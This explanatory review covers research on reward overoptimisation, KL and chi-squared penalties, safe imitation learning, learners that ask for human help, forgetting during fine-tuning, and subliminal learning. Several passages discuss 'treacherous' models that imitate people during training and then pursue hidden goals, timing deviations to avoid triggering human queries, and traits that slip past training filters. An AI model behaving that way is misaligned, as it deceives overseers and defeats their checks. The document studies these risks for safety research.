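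If V is not heavy-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly. The very high rewards then come from the error, and the trained model's answers are no better on average than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A KL penalty works much better if the reward's error X and the true utility V are independent and neither is heavy-tailed. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(U/β), where U is the reward. Since U = V + X, this equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If X and V are independent, the factor exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of V, so true utility rises as if the reward had no error.

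Assuming that reward errors are independent of an answer's quality is a strong assumption. If the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for middling ones, the highest rewards go almost entirely to middling answers, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward errors probably depend on quality, which could explain why earlier experiments found that true quality eventually falls as training continues.

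They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, not heavy-tailed. The results for random tokens were less clear. A search for high-scoring inputs found none that would let a policy gain much reward while staying close to the base model. A policy that produced the best input 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and other rewards may behave differently. Profit from trading shares, for example, is known to be heavy-tailed. A developer can cap such a reward, but a trading agent would then ignore the size of very large gains and losses.

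### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL divergence reacts weakly to rare answers because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between the ratio and 1:

D = ½ × average over the base model's answers of (π/b − 1)²

For the three policies in the table, D is about 50,000, 5 million and 500 million, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage all three. D rises as the KL divergence falls.

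A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, explains why. For any score that an answer can have, the change in its average when the trained model replaces the base model is at most

√(2D) × standard deviation of the score under the base model

This limit covers errors in the reward, even heavy-tailed ones, but only if their standard deviation is finite.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The method changes one line of *Direct Preference Optimization*, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips extreme values. The objective then includes both a chi-squared and a KL penalty.

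Suppose the base model gives some answer once in 100,000 queries, and a faulty reward gives that answer 1 and all others 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty alone gives the answer 18 percent of the time. Under the combined penalty, it gives the answer about 9 times in 100,000. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for an answer to the base model's grows roughly in proportion to R/β under the combined penalty, but can grow exponentially in R/β under KL alone.

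Their main theorem assumes that people's choices between pairs of answers follow a standard formula based on an unknown reward. It also assumes that the answers come from the reference model, and that the policies available to the learner include the ideal one and have bounded implied rewards. Under these assumptions, the trained model does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference model covers well. With a KL penalty, the guarantee depends on how well the reference model covers every policy the learner might choose, including very bad ones.

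In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference model gives a decent answer half the time. Two rare answers, one excellent and one terrible, happen to be missing from the data, so the learner may confuse them. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.01, a policy trained with the KL penalty alone gives the terrible answer almost always, while one trained with the combined penalty gives it about 0.24 percent of the time. Raising β to 0.1 reduces the KL policy's figure to about 1.5 percent. But they show that even with the best β for each amount of data, the KL method improves exponentially more slowly than the combined one.

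*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reaches a similar recommendation without requiring the reward to come from human comparisons. It assumes only that the reward used in training (the proxy) and the true reward are positively correlated (r > 0) when the base policy acts. For example, average traffic speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally.

The inequality above shows how such a correlation can guarantee an improvement. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

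gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(2D)

With r = 0.8 and D = 0.5, a gain of 0.9 in the proxy guarantees a gain of at least 0.12 in the true reward. Without a limit on D, the second term can outweigh the first.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to differences in how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, because small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose control and language-model training. In every setting, penalising differences in the situations reached gave higher true reward than penalising differences in actions alone. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of β than KL penalties and often gave higher true reward.

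These guarantees still compare the trained model with its base or reference policy. In the example with β = 0.1, suppose people give the faulty answer once in 10 million queries, so the base model already gives it 100 times as often as people do. The combined penalty allows about 880 times the human rate, compared with about 1.8 million times under KL alone. The stricter penalty helps a great deal, but it can't correct the base model's error.

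### Imitation without a reward

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend systems that only imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They also answer six arguments to the contrary.

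Three of these arguments involve a goal-directed part hidden inside the imitator.

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions could seek control of the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected the computation around it. It has no reason to adopt the more complicated belief that they also affect the outside world.
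- In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might, but point out that working out a plan for a simulated person doesn't carry the plan out.
- The last argument adapts a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. A hidden agent might imitate people during training to protect itself, then pursue its own goals once in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation gives it no reason to think about a future beyond the next training update. Its only useful role in training would be to approve the imitation, which a constant could do equally well, so training should wear it away.

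Cohen and Hutter concede that the reply about training isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. The 2019 paper claims only that such deception might happen, and its examples concern reinforcement learning. According to Cohen and Hutter, Hubinger nevertheless thinks the paper's reasoning applies to any kind of training.

According to the remaining arguments, an imitator could adopt a strange explanation of its data. Christiano proposed in 2016 that it might attribute the data to outside intelligences that insert well-timed mistakes, though he considers this only possible. Cohen and Hutter answer that an explanation without the intelligences would be simpler and fit the data equally well. In Branwen's 2022 story, an imitator comes to believe it is a character destined to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author wouldn't know how to take over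 the world, so a faithful imitation of the author wouldn't either.

Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" can be a simpler description than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to fit all its data, and that a program that imitates people in most contexts but acts optimally in a few would be oddly cumbersome.

That cumbersome program is essentially the twin in the theorem about Bayesian imitators, from a paper Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote. The two papers are consistent because one considers an imitator acting by itself and the other considers an imitator used as an anchor for an optimiser. Suppose the twins hold a billionth of the weight when a new event happens. An imitator that samples from its own predictions will follow them about once in a billion such events. An optimiser allowed to diverge from the imitator by 20.8 nats can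 follow them every time. A low probability of bad behaviour is enough to make the imitator fairly safe by itself, but an anchor has to make that probability so low that the optimiser can't raise it substantially within its limit.

Cohen and Hutter draw a similar line for regulators. They recommend restricting agents that plan over the long term and treating imitators more lightly.

The argument that an imitator won't do what no human has done is strongest for a single system that learns from people and acts like one of them. It doesn't directly cover thousands of fast copies working together, since a group can do things that no single person has done. Best-of-n sampling also weakens the argument, because it can make a rare answer common if the reward ranks that answer first. And if some of the demonstrations come from systems trained with rewards, we can no longer conclude that the imitator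 won't do something just because no human has.

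## Can a learner that asks people when it is unsure keep a guarantee?

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) studies an imitator that asks its human demonstrator to choose an action when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. The paper calls this request a query. Earlier theory of imitation learning, including DAgger's, assumes that the task restarts after each attempt. This imitator has a single run and learns while acting, so an early mistake can change everything that follows.

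### One step of the algorithm

The imitator begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model has a prior weight and assigns a probability to every action after every possible history. When the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights. This avoids the feedback loops of unfiltered retraining, but it requires an accurate record of who chose each action.

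Suppose an email assistant has three candidate models of the person it imitates.

| Model | Weight | Answer | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |

1. The assistant ranks the models by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01, all three stay.
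2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns, which is 0.60 for answering, 0.15 for forwarding and 0 for deleting.
3. These add up to 0.75. With the remaining probability of 0.25, the assistant asks the person to choose.

If model B describes the person exactly, each message the assistant receives is answered with probability 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.775 and otherwise forwarded, never deleted. An imitator that averaged the three models by weight would delete about 2 percent of messages, although the person never deletes any. If the assistant asks and the person forwards the message, B's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

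### Where the factor of one plus the request probability comes from

Let h(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and let θ be the probability of a request at this step. If the true model is among those the imitator kept, the lowest probability for a can't exceed h(a). Requests add θh(a), because the person then chooses as usual. So

π(a) ≤ h(a) + θh(a) = (1 + θ)h(a)

This limits the ratio at each step, and the limit tightens as requests become rarer. Over a whole run, the limits multiply. If θ is 0.1 for 20 steps and 0.001 for the next 1,000, any given run is at most about 18 times as likely as it would be if the person were acting. A constant limit of 1.1 over the same 1,020 steps would allow a factor of about 10⁴².

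An action that the person never takes has h(a) = 0, so the imitator never takes it either. This protects against the kind of twin that defeats KL anchors, a model that copies people until some event and then pursues a goal of its own. When the twin first departs from human behaviour, the true model still limits the probability of each action the imitator can take, and the disagreement between the two models makes the imitator more likely to ask the person. Once the person takes an action to which the twin gave zero probability, the twin's weight drops to zero.

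### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the true model's prior weight and A the number of possible actions. The first theorem limits requests:

average of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ s, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³

The sum stays finite however long the run lasts, so the request probability θ must shrink towards zero, though requests may never stop completely. The probability is cubed because the underlying result about Bayesian prediction limits the squared disagreement between models at steps where the imitator receives a human action. Those steps occur only with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ to the two from the square.

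By the second theorem, the probability that the imitator keeps the true model at every step is at least 1 − α/w. The imitator can't drop the true model while that model's weight is above α. The reciprocal of this weight starts at 1/w and on average never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

If the true model stays under consideration, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the person's. The KL divergence from imitator to person, the direction that matters for safety, grows no faster than t^(2/3) over the first t steps, so the average per step falls to zero.

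Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each client wants each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A client quits when the record favours some other set of probabilities by more than 100 to 1, so a client who always wants a star leaves after a single restaurant without one. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The algorithm asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

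The theorem about requests gives almost no information about this simulation. The simulation used 531,441 candidate models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, so s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the models start with equal weights. The second theorem is more informative because it limits the chance of ever dropping the true model to about 5 in a billion.

### Why the final bound is weaker than a ratio

The main theorem concerns any event that could happen in the first t steps. Let p be the event's probability when the person acts throughout, and let P be the probability, when the imitator acts, that the event happens and the true model is never dropped. Two obstacles prevent a proof that P is at most a modest multiple of p.

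Requests can become rare and still add up. If θ at step k is one over the square root of k, the cubes sum to about 2.6 however long the run lasts. Over a million steps, however, the imitator makes about 2,000 requests, and the product of the factors 1 + θ has more than 800 digits. In general, a limit of s on the sum of cubes allows the θs to add up to t^(2/3)s^(1/3). (The paper's outline of the proof gives the growth as t², but request probabilities over t steps can't add up to more than t.)

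The limit on requests is also only an average over runs. A rare event may happen precisely in the runs where requests continue for unusually long. Among the runs in which the event occurs, the average sum of cubes could be as high as s/P. Putting the two together gives

P ≤ p × exp(t^(2/3) (s/P)^(1/3))

P appears on both sides, and solving for it gives the theorem. For very small p, and leaving out a smaller logarithmic term, the limit on P is roughly

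t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p))]³

This limit approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Squaring the human probability of an already very rare event divides the limit by only about eight.

Even in a favourable case, the guarantee is of no practical use for events that people sometimes cause. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with half of the weight, α is 0.005 and the run lasts 100 steps. The theorem then guarantees that P is at most 1 percent only if the person's probability of causing the event is below about 1 in 10^43,000. For events that people never cause, the limit is exactly zero, so the imitator can cause one only if it drops the true model, which has a probability of at most 1 percent in this example.

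### Prior weight, threshold and fairness

All of these theorems assume realisability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often can't be met, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They suggest that a close approximation would plausibly also keep bad events unlikely, but don't prove it.

The true model also needs enough prior weight. Because α has to be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the prior halves with each extra bit in a model's shortest description, and the developer lowers α to match, ten extra bits multiply s by about a trillion. The developer can keep s smaller by letting the person make every choice for a while and using the resulting weights as the new prior. If half of the candidates confidently predict one action and half another, the true model's weight nearly doubles in one step. This helps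 little if the candidates agree about nearly everything at first.

A developer who doesn't know w has to guess how small α should be, and the paper offers no general method for choosing it. In the email example, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 would drop model C and reduce the request probability from 0.25 to 0.11. If C were the true model, the assistant would then answer 77 percent of messages, compared with the person's 60 percent. That ratio of 1.28 exceeds the supposed limit of 1.11.

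A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post in which Cohen presented the paper, imagined a much worse case with 10 billion equally weighted models. All but the true model imitate the demonstrator until the same moment and then kill him. With α = 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. With α below one in 10 billion, the imitator keeps every model, and the true model's disagreement with the others makes it ask the demonstrator at the critical moment.

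The bound on events also requires fairness. An environment is fair if its response to an action doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A demonstrator is fair if the record of past requests doesn't affect the demonstrator's actions. The proof needs both conditions because, as in any sequence-ratio bound, the environment's probabilities have to cancel. Fairness fails if a client trusts a recommendation less after learning that a machine made it, or if a driver who rarely has to take over becomes less attentive. A commenter on the post also warned that an action is a physically different event when a machine takes it instead of a person, and that something could exploit the difference.

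### How many requests could it take?

The post's title refers to the worry that a model chosen for its good predictions might contain a goal-directed part that later acts against its developers. The comments call such models treacherous. Christiano asked how many requests it would take to guard against them, and gave a hard case.

Suppose there are N equally plausible models of a person, one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On each decision, a different model disagrees with all the rest. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the correct model is the one that disagrees, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. On the other decisions, the model that disagrees is wrong. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. With a million models, it would need about a million requests, or one divided by the prior weight of the correct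 model. If each request eliminated half of the models, 20 would be enough. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a person could be below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would require an impossibly large number of requests.

Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, and said that his proven bound was worse. But he considered the case unrealistic. Most wrong models make ordinary mistakes, so the first observations should eliminate large fractions of them at a time, leaving only models that err very rarely. He also expected many of these to err at the same moments, because some moments are much better for causing harm, and a single request would then eliminate them all. If the models spread their errors out, they would use up more of the developers' requests, but no individual model would gain from doing so.

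Christiano replied that a competent treacherous model would avoid moments when many other models were likely to trigger a request. It would wait if a later opportunity carried less risk of discovery.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, sketched an algorithm for a simpler setting with two possible actions, in which each model predicts one of them with certainty. It assumes the developer knows an upper limit m on the total prior weight of treacherous models and a lower limit w on the prior weight of the true one. The learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. If one total exceeds the other by more than m, treacherous models can't have determined which total is larger, so the learner acts. It also acts if all the surviving models agree. Otherwise, it asks a person.

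While the surviving weight is much larger than m, each request eliminates about half of it. After that, each request eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least w. The number of requests is therefore roughly

log₂(1/m) + m/w

For m = 0.001 and w = one in a million, that is about 1,010 requests, compared with up to a million in the hard case. Christiano accepted that the sketch settles the question for people who always act the same way in the same situation. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number of requests to depend on the square of m/w.

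Cohen and Christiano still disagreed about the size of m/w. Cohen's best guess was that an honest model has a shorter description than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model must predict what the person would do and also compute when to deviate. Christiano pointed out that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a longer program and then run it, and a short description of a person might work this way. He gave significant probability to m/w being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A requirement that grows in proportion to m/w would then be too large to meet.

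Other commenters doubted that the method could work with neural networks. The learner asks for help only when its models disagree, and ordinary training produces one network rather than a ranked list of candidates. A developer could train several, but networks trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes, in which case the learner would not ask for help. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

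### When each imitator trains the next

In imitative amplification, each new model imitates a person who works with copies of the previous one. One commenter objected that a bound on the drift in a single round doesn't prevent drift over many rounds. Cohen agreed, and thought that the bounds should combine across rounds but that "they would definitely grow".

How fast an event's probability can grow over successive imitators depends on the type of bound. If each imitator makes any event at most 1.5 times as likely as its own demonstrator does, the tenth imitator makes it at most about 58 times as likely as the original person does. The proven bound allows much faster growth. In the earlier example with 100 steps, the theorem keeps the second imitator's probability below 1 percent only if the first imitator's is below about 1 in 10^43,000. To guarantee that the first imitator's probability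 is that low, the original person's would have to be 1 in 10^N, where N has more than 14,000 digits.

In a chain of imitators, only a probability of zero stays the same from one imitator to the next. If the original person never causes an event, no later imitator causes it as long as every imitator keeps the true model of its own demonstrator. If each round has a 1 percent chance of losing the true model, the chance of losing it at least once in ten rounds is at most 10 percent.

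Christiano raised a related problem for systems in which one answer depends on many consultations. If each of N consultations can raise the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of 1 + ε, then ε has to be about 1/N to keep the total factor small, just as with per-token limits. He expected the number of requests for human help to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, so more consultations would require more requests. Cohen thought his approach could achieve a limit of the form 1 + ε, but he hadn't proved it. He was 75 percent confident that his bound was loose because of the proof and not the algorithm.

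Repetition also makes realisability harder to satisfy. The first imitator can be a larger program than is needed to describe one person. The next imitator must have a candidate that describes the person together with copies of the first, and this target becomes more complicated every round. One commenter agreed that the target eventually becomes too complex to simulate exactly, but expected that an extension of Bayesian reasoning could handle this. Otherwise, the commenter thought, many rounds are like one longer run, which the developer can handle by lowering α and accepting more requests.

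### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A learner can also decide when to ask without weighing models of its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid Bayesian inference in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* because it is hard to compute in complex environments. Their learner asks when its situation differs too much from those in which it has already received help. It never observes how dangerous an action was, and learns only what its mentor would do.

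They describe each situation by n numbers and assume what they call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar situation instead of taking the action the mentor would choose in the current one, the chance of a catastrophe at that step changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. L is a constant that the learner doesn't need to know.

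That assumption alone isn't enough for a guarantee. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner's requests for help become rare, the worst case is near-certain catastrophe, even when the mentor is always safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use help from one section to tell which action is safe in another. Suppose L = 1 and there are a million sections, 10,000 requests and a billion steps. The learner never asks for help in at least 99 percent of the sections, so it guesses wrongly there about half the time. Each wrong guess has an average chance of 1 in 4 million of causing a catastrophe, but over a billion steps the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻¹²⁴.

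The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class of limited complexity. It runs a standard learning algorithm that sometimes asks the mentor at random, which limits how often its choice differs from the mentor's. Before acting, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it finds none, it asks. Any remaining mistake then adds little risk, because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation.

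For example, with L = 1, a single feature and a million steps, the learner makes about 100,000 requests and about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 1 percent. As the number of steps grows, both this total and the share of steps with a request approach zero.

The result weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With ten features, the same formulas give about 720,000 requests in a million steps, and the limit on the added risk is about 50 percent. Halving that limit would take about 2 million times as many steps, compared with eight times as many for a single feature.

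| | Conservative Bayesian imitation | Asking in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator or mentor | May act at random and respond to the whole history | Takes one fixed action in each situation |
| What the learner needs | A weighted list that includes the true model, and a small enough α | A limited class that includes the mentor's policy, and a way to measure distance |
| Assumption about the world | Responds the same whoever chose the action | Similar situations have similar risks |
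| What the guarantee limits | The probability of any event | The added chance of catastrophe |

Both approaches need a form of realisability, but the second doesn't depend on a prior weight. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every measure of danger that satisfies local generalisation, but it doesn't cover a person who gives different answers to the same question, so it can't ensure that a learner reproduces the variety of human answers.

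The distance between two situations must also be large when they call for different actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar. The learner needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not a full description of the situation.

A useful system has to do its work as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to tasks in which actions permanently change later situations. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point. Some earlier guarantees compare the two only in situations that the learner has reached, so a learner that has already ruined everything counts as successful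 because the mentor could do no better from there.

The learner's average reward per step provably approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rare. The total shortfall can still grow with the length of the run. Ignoring constants, the proven upper limit on that shortfall over a million steps is about 32,000 with one feature and about 530,000 with ten, and the maximum possible reward is a million.

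## Which assumptions hold for language models in use?

The two reward conditions are the easiest assumptions to check, because developers choose the reward and often publish it. The strict condition, that the reward depends only on the query, fails because developers reward correct answers above wrong ones. They do this because a query-only reward can't improve a model's answers.

The weaker condition, a query-and-answer reward with independent queries, holds for part of current training. It holds when a developer trains on a fixed list of mathematics problems with an answer key, because no solution affects which problem comes next. It doesn't hold for agents that use software tools, which read the result of each command before choosing the next. Every action therefore changes the next context, and the reward often arrives only at the end, when a set of tests passes or fails. The developer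 can restore the condition by treating the whole run as one answer. But a run may contain 100,000 tokens, so a limit on each token's probability ratio would have to be extremely tight to keep the whole run's ratio small.

Developers can't enforce such a limit relative to people, because they don't know people's probabilities. The training recipes for DeepSeek's R1 and for DeepTool don't keep the model close to a fixed reference either.

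### Staying near the starting model

A model trained without a KL penalty can still stay close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use. Some copies learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), while others learned through GRPO from a reward for success, with no KL penalty. They then tested all the copies on six benchmarks of existing skills such as common sense, instruction following and programming. The copies trained with rewards improved on the new task and lost almost none of their existing skills. The copies trained on examples forgot more as they got better at the new task, most sharply in mathematics.

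The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task's queries, predicted how much the trained model forgot. A quadratic function of that divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image classifier.

The classifier had to judge whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the classifier's existing predictions and trained a copy on it. That copy forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning isn't needed to preserve skills. It samples from the model itself, which mostly strengthens correct answers the model already gives, while examples from elsewhere can train the model to give correct answers it would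 rarely have given.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a formula for the extra divergence that results when training changes which correct answers a model prefers. Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 60 percent of the time, and training raises the correct total to 90 percent. If the two correct answers keep equal shares, the divergence from the starting model to the new one is 0.75 nats. If one rises to 89 percent and the other falls to 1 percent, the total is still 90 percent but the divergence is 1.38 nats. A filter with a fixed pass mark avoids this extra divergence because it keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

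Training a model on its own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured how much they got worse at other tasks, including two safety tests. Models trained on correct answers that the initial model had written in advance lost considerably more on those other tasks than models trained with GRPO, for the same gain on the target task. Generating new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

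One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample fits the model to its chance features. Most of these runs made only two passes through the data for a single task, so they provide little evidence about drift over many rounds.

Some newer methods use the model as its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of the model, the teacher, gets extra information, such as a worked demonstration. A second copy, which doesn't get that information, learns to answer as the teacher does. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO on a programming benchmark. Models trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's successful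 answers learned less and forgot more.

How far the student moves depends on how much the extra information changes the teacher. *CRISP* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning by instructing the teacher copy to be concise. It derives a limit on how far the student can diverge from the starting model, which depends on the effect of this instruction. *CRISP* predicts that the effect will be small on hard problems, where most reasoning steps are necessary. By contrast, *Denser ≠ Better* concludes that a teacher copy with its own preferences among correct answers causes additional forgetting, if forgetting follows KL divergence as it did in experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal.

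All of these experiments measure change from a starting model. The Qwen and Llama models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to do more than predict human text, so a model can stay close to them without being close to human behaviour. The tests also measure accuracy, and a model can keep the same score while it stops giving answers that people give only rarely.

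### Five generations without human text

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* includes a more direct measurement, the loss on real text. Two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, went through five generations of retraining on their own unfiltered outputs, while matched controls trained on fresh real text. Each generation used about 5.1 million tokens, and the self-trained models sampled theirs at the learned probabilities.

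By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on held-out real text was 2.13 times its control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Pythia's average loss was about 0.75 nats per token higher than its control's. At that average gap, the self-trained model assigns a 100-token passage of real text a probability more than 10³² times smaller than the control does.

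Among the controls, which were trained on fresh real text, Pythia's perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 before levelling off, while Gemma's improved. Continued training alone therefore explains part of Pythia's decline.

The test was also deliberately harsh, with no human data after the start, no filter and no earlier samples. It shows what can happen when fresh human data stops completely, which is not how developers usually train. The researchers also ran each lineage only once, and they measured perplexity on human text, which barely reflects whether the model writes things people never would.

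The researchers were mainly interested in the models' internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes this activity through a small number of active features, which researchers then try to interpret. An autoencoder trained on the original model described each later generation less accurately. In Gemma, the loss of accuracy was largest in a late layer and slight in an early one. Retraining the autoencoder on each generation mostly restored its accuracy, but in Pythia, information such as a text's topic remained spread across more features than before. A developer who uses such a tool to watch for drift would have to retrain it as the model changes, and individual features might still become less informative.

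Perplexity can't be used to tell whether realisability holds. The true human policy would have the lowest possible average loss on human text, but nobody knows that minimum, because part of the loss comes from people's own unpredictability. If one model predicts human text better than another, the worse model can't match people exactly. Realisability could still hold for the worse model, since some other setting of its parameters might match them, but an exact match seems very unlikely for a finite model of everything people write.

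### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter removes bad training examples only if the verifier can detect them. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait of the model that wrote its training examples, even though none of the examples looks bad.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect. They gave a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained another copy of the same model on the lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the second copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

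Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small training step then moves the teacher's parameters by d. Let J be the table of how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

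s = η JᵀJ d

The part of this movement that goes in the teacher's direction is

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's, whatever outputs the student trains on. If both steps are small and the teacher's was a gradient step towards some trait, the student's step can't reduce that trait.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its preference for owls is 3a + b. Training the teacher on owls raises a by 3 and b by 1. The student trains only on an unrelated output, a − b, which is now 2 higher in the teacher. With η = 0.1, the student raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.2. Its preference for owls rises by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, although its training data didn't mention owls and b moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's. If the student were a different model, whose preference for owls was b − 3a,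 the same step would lower that preference by 0.8, which is why the theorem requires a shared starting point.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only near that starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using a small classifier with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters and trained only on the teacher's spare outputs for images of random noise, yet it classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent by chance.

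In that experiment, the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition at 78 percent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. They also tried a KL penalty that kept the spare outputs close to the starting model's early in training and then faded out, but the student still reached 49 percent accuracy. So a temporary penalty on the outputs used for training did little to limit changes in other outputs.

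In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain that, in this kind of experiment, more spare outputs let more of the teacher's change through, and random noise works better than real images because it activates more of the shared network.

#### How general is the effect in language models?

Gisler, He and Qiu tested training on ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained related keywords. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Compared with a copy trained on an ordinary model's paraphrases, it chose dolphins 19.1 points more often when the paraphrasing model had been told to love dolphins, and eagles 11.1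 points more often when that model had been told to love eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were two to three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

The dolphin effect was nearly as large, at 18.1 points, when every sentence insulted dolphins. A separate judge rejected only 1 to 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases in these tests, so careless filtering probably doesn't explain the result.

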